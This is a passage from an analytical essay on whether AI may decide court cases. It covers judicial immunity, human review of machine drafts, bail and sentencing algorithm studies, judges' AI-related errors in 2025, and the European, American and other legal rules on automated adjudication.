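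It is weak evidence, because a hurried person could also miss a heading, and a modern language model would probably recognise one in ordinary letters. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI*, notes that nothing in the federal decision supports the claim that she used AI. Phillips was also a poor choice of litigant to test the law. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted this as at least his tenth federal case over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none of them.

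On 12 August 2026 the federal judge, Gloria Navarro, permanently dismissed the case. Phillips had argued that a ruling made without any human thought wasn't a "judicial act". Navarro applied the usual test, which considers whether the act is a normal function of a judge, whether it happened in chambers, whether it concerned a case before that judge, and whether the events arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal function, this ruling was about Phillips's own case, and he hadn't claimed that the events happened outside chambers. He had also cited no legal authority showing that relying on AI removes a judge's jurisdiction.

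Navarro didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may leave a ruling to it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains in *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (Reason, 2026) that the lawsuit fails under this decision even if everything Phillips alleged is true. A single trial judge's decision doesn't bind other federal courts, but this one applies the well-established rule of judicial immunity.

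The case reverses the responsibility gap. To make Parlade pay for the ruling, Phillips had to argue that it wasn't really hers. The court treated it as hers however she had produced it, so she didn't have to pay. Judging by this decision, American law clearly treats a ruling as the judge's own even when the judge relies on AI, but it doesn't give the person who lost a claim for damages.

### What a judge still owes

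Immunity removes liability, the duty to pay or suffer a legal penalty, but not answerability, since a judge who can't be sued may still owe an explanation. Volokh notes that Phillips could raise his complaint on appeal, through a petition asking a higher court to step in, or in disciplinary proceedings. Immunity also has limits. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Wisconsin judge cannot claim immunity in immigration obstruction case* reports that a judge accused of helping a man avoid immigration agents couldn't use immunity to stop her criminal prosecution.

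The judge who jails the robbery defendant has to give written findings and reasons. The defendant can ask a higher court to review them, and he can complain to a disciplinary body if she behaved improperly. She may also worry about whether she was right.

These duties are weaker than they look. An appeal court reviews the decision but usually doesn't call the judge to explain it. In Bovens's terms, a forum passes judgment, but the consequences fall mostly on the ruling rather than the judge. Discipline is meant for misconduct, and an honest mistake about risk usually doesn't qualify. Law360's *Georgia Judge Aims To Escape Suit Alleging Wrongful Jailing* describes a witness who sued a judge for having her arrested during her parents' divorce trial. The judge said that the state's conduct commission had examined the incident and found no breach of the rules, and she asked the federal court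 to dismiss the lawsuit on the grounds of immunity.

A machine could fulfil some of the same duties. It could give reasons, though they might not be the ones that produced its decision, and defendants could appeal to a person. A court could withdraw a faulty model, which would protect later defendants without punishing anyone. But the machine could not be sorry about the hospital letter or recognise that it had wronged the man. A human judge can, and the man can reasonably want that from her even if she never pays him compensation.

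Because judges have immunity, human judging doesn't ensure that anyone is held liable for mistakes, but something could still be lost if judges stopped deciding cases. How much would be lost depends on whether people can get an answer from a judge. A defendant whose appeal takes longer than his detention gets his answer too late to help him, and a judge who signs whatever an AI system writes may have no reasons of her own to give him.

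The tenant is in a different position, because the adjudicator's decision is already final and he may never speak to her. If a machine decided her claim, and the scheme required a staff member to reread the file and reply whenever a tenant asked why she had lost, she could get a fuller answer than she gets from a human adjudicator now.

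## Does a human who approves the machine's decision bear real responsibility?

The usual compromise is to let the machine propose a decision and have a person approve it. In the detention case, software would recommend jail and draft the reasons, and a judge would read the draft and sign the order. Legally, the order would then be hers. But the defendant gains little from that signature if the judge had no real chance to notice that the draft was wrong.

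### What counts as control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics argued that having a person somewhere in the chain of command might not be enough to prevent mistakes or keep anyone accountable. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The "tracing" condition requires that what the system does can always be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for it.

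The conditions adapt an idea about free will called guidance control. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons.

Suppose a court considers missed hearings because they can suggest that someone will flee. A system that treats a hospital stay as flight doesn't track that reason, even if it follows its instructions perfectly. A judge's signature wouldn't change this unless she noticed the problem. Tracing responsibility may also lead to someone other than the judge, such as the administrator who tested the software and knows what it tends to overlook.

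So having a person approve every case is not necessary for meaningful control, and may not be enough for it. A deposit scheme could meet both conditions if its managers understood their software and had tested it well, even if nobody read the individual claims. That seems too little for detention, because the defendant is owed an answer from someone who has considered his case.

### People who absorb the blame

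Someone can also take the blame for a decision they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The press blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that a badly designed control room gave them false information and that managers had ignored a clogged pipe for weeks.

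A judge could end up in a similar position. Suppose the draft leaves out the defendant's hospital letter, and the court gives the judge ten minutes for a file that takes forty to read. If she signs, reporters will blame her for jailing a man who had a good excuse. But the people who set her workload had more control over whether anyone would find the letter.

She still has a power that the plant operators lacked, because nothing happens to the defendant until she signs. She can refuse to sign, or complain that she can't do the job properly in ten minutes. A senior judge with a secure post who never complains shares responsibility for the arrangement, but a junior official who would lose her job for working too slowly has a much better excuse.

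### Most overrides of a bail score were mistakes

Judges who can reject a machine's advice often do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

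A judge might override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than it does, which wouldn't show that she predicts badly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 83% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 83% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest. For those who had been kept in jail, they extrapolated from lenient judges, much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

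In this comparison, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so policing is unlikely to explain them.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.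 The two groups had similar experience and politics, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would require identifying them, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for that.

These judges also worked in conditions that made careful review difficult. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The study is strong evidence that hurried overrides do more harm than good, but it doesn't show what the same judges would do if they had time to ask about a missed court date.

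### Mercy and race in Virginia

Bail judges in that city could lawfully consider only risk. Sentencing judges may consider other things, so they may depart from a risk score on purpose. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges used Virginia's risk score for non-violent offenders. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one.

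The researchers compared offenders who had the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. People under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older people to avoid jail or prison. In the group with the highest scores, Black offenders were about 3 percentage points less likely than white offenders to avoid incarceration. The racial difference among low-risk offenders wasn't statistically significant.

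Judges use the same discretion to make both departures, but the two are very different morally. A judge who spares a 20-year-old because of his age can say so openly, and others can argue with her about it, but she has no acceptable explanation for treating a Black offender more harshly than a white one with the same score. In a 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as a sign that judges had aims other than those the score was meant to serve.

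Strictly following the score would have removed judges' leniency toward young offenders without clearly helping Black offenders. In the 2019 paper's simulation, strict compliance raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders. The actual rise after Virginia introduced the score was 4 points. Strict compliance also raised Black offenders' chance of incarceration by 3.7 points relative to white offenders, although this result depended on how the researchers defined strict compliance.

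A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions did find a racial difference among low-risk offenders. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges disproportionately refused to give Black offenders the alternatives to jail that the software recommended. The study's lead researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, reported that about 14% of people reoffended when judges followed a recommendation against jail, compared with about 26% when judges jailed them anyway. He concluded that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. But judges may have correctly picked out the more dangerous people for jail, which would explain part of the gap.

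### Ignoring a score and deferring to a draft

These override rates seem to conflict with the common fear of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the research that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In one laboratory experiment they describe, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, where one judge explained his attitude to the risk score by saying, "I also don't go to psychics," the score's influence faded over time.

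The same studies also contain evidence that judges defer to the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the algorithm's recommendation switched from release to detention. In Virginia, people whose scores were just low enough for a recommendation against jail were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people whose scores were just too high, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People just above and just below a cutoff pose nearly the same risk, so much of the difference must come from the recommendation. Judges can therefore reject advice often and still let it influence them in borderline cases.

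Judges may also follow the machine's recommendation to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Afterwards they returned to their usual habits, and misconduct had hardly changed. Albright gave a similar explanation for the effect of lenient recommendations in Kentucky. A judge who agrees with the machine to protect her career isn't reviewing its decision.

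A judge can agree with a machine often without deferring to it. The judge in the Wisconsin trial usually agreed with the Public Safety Assessment even when she hadn't seen it. So it is hard to tell from a judge's rate of agreement whether she is checking the machine's work.

Judges may defer more to drafts than to scores. A judge who disagrees with a score can make a different order, but one who disagrees with a ten-page draft has to find the flaw and write a replacement. A draft also includes only some of the facts. If it leaves out a hospital letter, nothing on the page will prompt the judge to look for it. The reassuring evidence about over-reliance doesn't settle this, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk scores and excluded systems that write documents. To find out, courts would need experiments in which judges receive drafts with known mistakes.

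Lord Sales thinks automation bias becomes more dangerous as machines improve, because people stop checking something that is usually right. He fears that the human reviewer will gradually become a rubber stamp. A judge who reads 40 of the machine's drafts a week will see about two bad ones a week if one in 20 is wrong, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see about two a year and may no longer be looking for them. He also warns that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical abilities.

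The policy scholar Ben Green has criticised laws that rely on human oversight for similar reasons. He argues that people are often unable to correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the promise of oversight can make officials more willing to adopt a faulty algorithm. The override studies support his first point. The judges in them weren't passive, but they overrode the algorithm in the wrong cases, which is a failure of oversight just as approving everything would be.

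### Two orders that nobody had checked

Two American federal judges withdrew decisions in 2025 after their staff had used AI. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order that stopped Mississippi from enforcing a ban on diversity programmes in public schools. The order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted state law and cited a case that doesn't exist (Insurance Journal, 2025). In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help draft the order. The court had published an early draft by mistake, and he replaced it three days later after the defendants pointed out the errors.

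The other case was a securities lawsuit in New Jersey. The judge, Neals (2025), wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against the policy of his chambers. His opinion of 30 June contained invented quotations, and it stayed on the record for more than three weeks before defence lawyers wrote to the court about the errors. Neals also said an unchecked draft had gone out by mistake. He had told staff about his ban on AI only in conversation, and has since put it in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft before it reaches him.

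Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked both judges for an explanation, argued in a speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that it doesn't matter which member of staff made the mistake, because judges issue orders in their own names. He seems right about these two judges. They ran their own offices and could have required somebody to check the citations, so they weren't moral crumple zones. If the public had blamed only the intern and the clerk, it would have overlooked much of the judges' responsibility for supervising them.

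Both cases show that the parties can't tell from a judge's name on an order whether anyone has checked it. They don't test whether a careful judge would catch an AI system's mistakes, because both drafts had skipped the usual review, and neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the order before it went out. In both cases, the parties' lawyers found the mistakes. Grassley worried that the truth might never have come out if the same thing had happened to someone too poor to hire a lawyer. The tenant in the deposit case is too poor to hire one.

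### When review makes decisions worse

Even a conscientious reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of the errors but wrongly reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions. That adds 38 errors, so the total rises from 50 to 68. The second column of figures shows the same reviewer working with a machine that gets 200 cases wrong.

| | Machine wrong in 50 cases | Machine wrong in 200 cases |
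|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer catches | 20 | 80 |
| Errors she misses | 30 | 120 |
| Correct decisions she wrongly reverses | 38 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 68 | 152 |

In both columns, the reviewer catches 40% of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 4% of its correct decisions. At those rates, she improves accuracy only if the machine gets more than about 9% of cases wrong. Courts that improve their software without improving their reviewers could therefore reach a point where review makes decisions less accurate, without noticing.

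Her review can still benefit the people involved, even though it adds 18 errors. If she has read each file, everyone who loses can ask her why, including the 68 people with wrong decisions. If one of them shows her what she missed, she can recognise the mistake and reopen the case.

In deposit disputes over £900, 18 errors send £16,200 to the wrong people, or about £16 for each of the 1,000 claims. Many tenants and landlords might think that a fair price for having somebody to answer them. In detention cases, whether the errors are acceptable depends on which decisions the reviewer reverses. If her 38 mistakes all release people who then miss court, the defendants have little to complain about, though victims might have more. If they all jail people whom the machine would rightly have released, those people spend weeks in jail because of a reviewer who was supposed to protect them.

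The court can reduce the errors that the reviewer adds by having a second person check the reversals. The reviewer wants to reverse 58 decisions and is right about 20 of them. Suppose a colleague reads those 58 files and approves 15 of the 20 good reversals but only 8 of the 38 bad ones. That leaves 35 uncorrected errors and adds 8 new ones, for a total of 43, compared with 50 for the machine by itself. A person still reads every file, and the court needs only 58 extra readings. This works only if the colleague judges independently, since someone who always agreed with the reviewer would leave the total at 68.

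### More than a signature

The reviewer is fully responsible for the 38 decisions she wrongly reversed. Her responsibility for the 30 errors she missed depends on whether the court gave her a fair chance to find them.

The human reviewer needs enough time to read each file. If a file takes 40 minutes and she works a seven-hour day, she can review about ten. If the court sends her 40 a day, she can't properly read most of them, and the people who set that workload should answer for much of what she misses.

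She also needs the original papers, because a machine's summary will usually leave out whatever the machine failed to pick up. And she needs to know what kinds of mistake the machine tends to make. Judges often lack this knowledge. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the risk tool they used, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

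Her authority to reject the draft has to be real as well as formal. If she must write a page of explanation whenever she disagrees but can approve with one click, the court is giving her an incentive to agree. Ho suggests that judges should pause and reconsider before departing from AI advice, which might prevent some of the biased departures in Virginia. But a rule that applied only to departures would also discourage the good ones. A better rule would require a short reason for every decision, including approvals.

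The most useful safeguard is probably to have the judge read the file and write down a provisional decision, with her main reason for it, before she sees the machine's draft. Otherwise a well-written draft could pull her towards its conclusion, much as the dice influenced sentences in the sentencing experiment. If her decision and the draft agree, the defendant has two independent opinions rather than one that the judge merely signed. If they disagree, she knows where to look more carefully. The court could also measure how often the draft changed her mind and whether those changes improved her decisions.

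If a judge reaches her own view of the case first, she loses most of the time the machine was supposed to save, but she stays in practice at the work Lord Sales fears judges will forget how to do. The extra time seems justified for detention decisions, because she can then give the defendant reasons that are really hers.

A deposit scheme probably couldn't afford to do this for more than a random sample of claims. For the rest, it would be more honest to tell the tenant that a machine decided her claim, and that a person will reread the file if she asks, than to have an adjudicator sign hundreds of awards a day. If the scheme called those signatures "human review", she might not ask for a real review.

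## What does the law now require of the human judge?

Few laws say outright that a judge must be a human being, probably because lawmakers took it for granted. The rules that now govern AI in courts come from human rights treaties, data protection law, court rulings and policies senior judges have written for their colleagues. Some forbid automated adjudication, some only require a person to review what a machine produces, and some are advice.

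### Can a machine be a "tribunal"?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, applies when a court decides someone's civil rights or a criminal charge. It guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time by an "independent and impartial tribunal ...". The article doesn't explicitly require a tribunal to consist of people, and whether it must is still an open question.

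One ruling of the European Court of Human Rights suggests that a judge must be human. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the Court held that a tribunal, by its nature, consists of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity. A machine might be competent, but it is hard to see how one could have moral integrity. However, the case was about a minister who had appointed human judges improperly, so the Court had no reason to consider machines.

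*Why a Human Court?* (Górski, 2023) examines whether an AI court could meet each requirement of Article 6. Górski finds no special problem with independence. Critics say that programmers and training data determine a machine's judgments in advance, but he answers that education, background and prejudice "program" human judges too. Independence means that nobody improperly interferes with the decision, which technical safeguards could in principle ensure.

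Górski thought AI could not yet meet the Court's standard of fairness, which requires a tribunal to examine the parties' arguments and evidence properly. He doubted that it could follow changing social attitudes, such as how much exaggeration people accept in public criticism. He also doubted that it could weigh complicated evidence, though he thought it might manage simple disputes such as unpaid invoices. And he thought it could not judge when a breakdown in government meant that courts should step in.

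Górski limited his argument to AI "in its current state of development", and language models have improved a lot since 2023. If he is right about what Article 6 requires, a good enough machine could satisfy it.

The Convention is stricter about detention. Under Article 5, the police must bring an arrested suspect promptly before "a judge or other officer authorised by law to exercise judicial power". In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the Court held that this officer must personally hear the suspect. Software would have great difficulty meeting these requirements if the robbery defendant were in a European country.

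The deposit case is easier because people can give up their right to a court by agreeing freely and clearly to arbitration, and the scheme can decide a dispute only if both tenant and landlord agree. A government could also let an agency's software decide first, because the Court accepts a first decision by a body that doesn't meet Article 6 if a court can then reconsider the facts and the law in full. The Court is stricter with ordinary courts, and held in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) that a criminal court of first instance must itself meet the standard, even if the defendant can appeal. Lord Sales's proposal that AI should decide first, subject to review by a human court, is therefore easier to defend legally for planning or welfare decisions than for trials.

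### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 allows an automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person still has the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The article therefore forbids automated adjudication by default, but a national parliament could permit it.

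A court might try to avoid Article 22 by having a judge look at the machine's output before signing. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could have said that a person made its decision, and the woman would have lost the protection of Article 22.

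A separate directive from 2016 covers data that police and criminal courts use to deal with crime. It also forbids solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. If the reasoning in *SCHUFA* applies there, a bail score that judges nearly always followed could itself count as the decision. It isn't clear how much reliance on the score would be too much, or how anyone could tell whether a judge had relied on it or had independently reached the same conclusion.

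Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" if people can learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. It is stricter about sensitive data such as health records. Under data protection law, an English deposit scheme could probably let software decide the tenant's claim if a staff member would reconsider the decision at her request. The scheme's own rules might still require a human adjudicator.

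### The AI Act's missing ban

The sentence people often cite to show that the EU's AI Act forbids robot judges has limited legal force. It comes from *Recital 61*, which states that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals introduce an EU law and explain the purpose of its articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals don't bind on their own, although courts read the articles in their light.

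The binding text regulates judicial AI without banning it. Its list of "high-risk" uses, reprinted by the legal website Springlex, includes helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court), as in the deposit scheme. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't prohibit it. The system's makers must show that it works accurately and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14 of the act, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and reject its output.

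Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because the draft guidelines classify systems by their purpose. In the examples on the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, software that drafts decisions in small claims is high-risk, while software that transcribes hearings, builds a chronology or assigns cases to judges by workload is not. An exemption covers a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out facts the draft doesn't address, as long as it doesn't suggest what to conclude from them. Such a tool could alert the judge that she had overlooked the hospital letter.

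Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and moved the start date for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

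Article 5 of the AI Act, which is already in force, bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to criminal activity. It also applies only to predictions of offending, so it wouldn't cover a score that predicted only missed court dates.

### What American courts allow

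The leading American decision on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, the judge mentioned the score at sentencing, and Loomis got six years in prison. He argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. His reasons were that the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he couldn't check it, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took account of his sex.

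The court ruled against him. It thought it was enough that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and it accepted that using sex made the prediction more accurate. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the decisive factor in whether that person can be safely supervised in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score relies on group data, and that there are concerns about racial disparities.

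It is hard to tell whether a factor was decisive. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and he may well have been right. But as the dice experiment showed, people don't always know what has influenced them. A judge can follow the *Loomis* rules by writing down other reasons, even if those reasons didn't drive her decision.

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it concerns sentencing. In the robbery defendant's case, the federal statute assigns the detention decision to a "judicial officer". Congress clearly meant a person, so letting software order detention by itself would almost certainly require a new law, which defendants could challenge under the Constitution.

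Federal judges' own use of AI is governed mostly by guidance. In July 2025, the courts' administrative office sent them interim guidance, warning against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. The office recommended that judges verify anything AI produces, reminded them that they are accountable for work done with its help, and encouraged individual courts to write their own policies. Binding rules on AI in litigation seem unlikely to come soon. Overley (2026) reported in November that the judiciary was close to shelving a prominent rule-making project because of concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

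### Policies that judges have written

In England and Wales, the main document is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which Lord Justice Birss issued on 9 October. It is the judiciary's policy rather than an act of Parliament, and it guides senior judges and officials who introduce AI into the courts. Under the statement, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable". Judges may use only approved tools, with web access turned off.

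In 2023 Birss became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He said he had asked it for something he already knew and could check, and that he took full personal responsibility for the result. The policy works well for a judge who already knows the answer, but less well for one who receives a draft about an unfamiliar file.

China's rule is the most emphatic. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on the use of AI in the country's courts. The opinion is an instruction to lower courts, not a statute. Under it, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output may serve only as a reference, and the people who make the decision bear ultimate responsibility.

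In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judgment that contained answers from ChatGPT. A judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment, and he asked the chatbot whether the law exempted such a child. The Court held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and it ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines. It also held that the judge hadn't violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. The order of events would also matter for a judge who writes down a provisional view of a detention case before reading the machine's draft.

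In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy for the district courts it supervises. The policy forbids judges from using AI tools to reach findings or decide cases, on the ground that judges are fully responsible for the content of their judgments.

Two international documents support a similar position, though neither is binding. In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published guidelines advising courts to use AI to assist judges rather than replace them. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, went further in a 2025 report to the General Assembly, concluding that a fair trial requires access to a human judge. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts whose reports can influence courts.

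| Rule | Legal force | Position on automated adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention, Article 6 | Binding treaty | Unsettled |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Forbids it unless a law, a contract or consent allows it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding | Mostly permits it, with human review on request |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Requires human oversight; only a recital rules out machine decisions |
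| *State v. Loomis* | Binding in Wisconsin | Forbids a risk score from deciding the sentence |
| US interim guidance | Advice | Advises against it |
| UK position statement | Judicial policy | Forbids it and requires review of every output |
| Chinese Supreme People's Court opinion | Judicial policy | Forbids it, however good the technology |
| Colombian ruling T-323 | Binding ruling | Forbids replacing the judge |
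| Kerala High Court policy | Binding on the state's district courts | Forbids it |
| UNESCO guidelines | Advice | Advise against it |
| UN Special Rapporteur | Expert opinion | Regards a human judge as part of a fair trial |

### Inaccurate machines or responsible judges?

A rule that exists because machines make mistakes becomes harder to justify as they improve, but one that exists because a person must be responsible for the decision could remain justified however accurate machines become.

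The AI Act belongs mostly to the first group. *Recital 61* bases the high-risk label on "potential biases, errors and opacity", all of which better systems could reduce. It also states that the final decision must remain human, but gives no separate reason. *Loomis* also rests largely on doubts about the tool. Several of the court's warnings would be unnecessary if a vendor published its formula, tested the score on local defendants and showed that it treated racial groups fairly. The demand for independent reasons might still apply, because it concerns what a judge owes the person she sentences.

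The policies judges have written mostly appeal to responsibility. China's says that progress in the technology makes no difference, and Kerala's gives the judge's responsibility as its reason. In Britain, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which announced the previous year's guidance, emphasised judges' personal responsibility for "all material produced in their name".

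However, these policies state that judges are responsible for their decisions and rarely explain why nobody else could be. A legislature could, for example, make a court's president answer for every decision a machine makes. Briggs describes Brazilian rules that make a judge who uses a commercial language model personally and entirely responsible for the decision and the information in it, but impose no equivalent liability when a judge uses a tool the court has approved. If responsibility can depend on which tool a judge uses, the fact that judges are responsible now doesn't prove that they have to be.

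A rule about responsibility also doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the case, since a judge who signs drafts without reading them is still formally accountable for them. The British statement avoids part of this problem by also forbidding the use of AI to replace a judge's reasoning, but it is hard to see how anyone outside the judge's chambers could check whether she had reasoned through the case herself.

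Some of the rules are instead meant to let people challenge a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them a chance to express their view, and the Strasbourg case law requires a tribunal to examine what they say. A machine that took their arguments into account and could revise its decision might satisfy much of this, but Article 22 would still give them a right to human intervention. None of these texts settles whether people have a moral right to a human judge, because a legislature may adopt a rule for safety, out of caution or because voters want it.

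### Who should make the choice?

Briggs thinks judges shouldn't decide whether robots should replace them, because this is a "democratic question" that depends on what the public wants and how much tax people will pay for the human parts of the process. But he wants judges to work out what they contribute that machines can't, and to argue for it in public. He points out that judges take an oath to deliver justice without fear or favour, whereas a few companies, mostly American, own the AI platforms and owe Britain no loyalty.

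He also insists on openness. He doubts that litigants would be getting the human decision they expect if an AI system planned how to decide a case and wrote the first draft, and the judge only approved the plan and reviewed the draft. Voters can't make a democratic choice about something courts do without telling them. Brazil's rules let judges decide whether to mention AI in a written decision, though the court's internal system must record that they used it. That record could help an auditor, but the person who lost the case might never learn that the judge used AI.

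If Briggs is right, the British position statement is only provisional, because a judge issued it and Parliament could decide otherwise. Parliament has already been more permissive about automated decisions in general than judges have been about automating their own work.

His argument is more convincing for deposits than for detention. Almost any voter might rent a flat, so voters who accept a quick machine decision about £900 are accepting it for themselves too. Few of them expect to be in the robbery defendant's position, and they might be willing to save money on other people's hearings. Human rights law exists partly to stop majorities from making that kind of choice. Under current law, a European parliament could probably let a machine decide deposit disputes if the parties agreed or a court could rehear the case. If it did the same for pretrial detention, a prisoner could challenge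 the law in Strasbourg, arguing that Article 5 entitles him to a judge who hears him in person.
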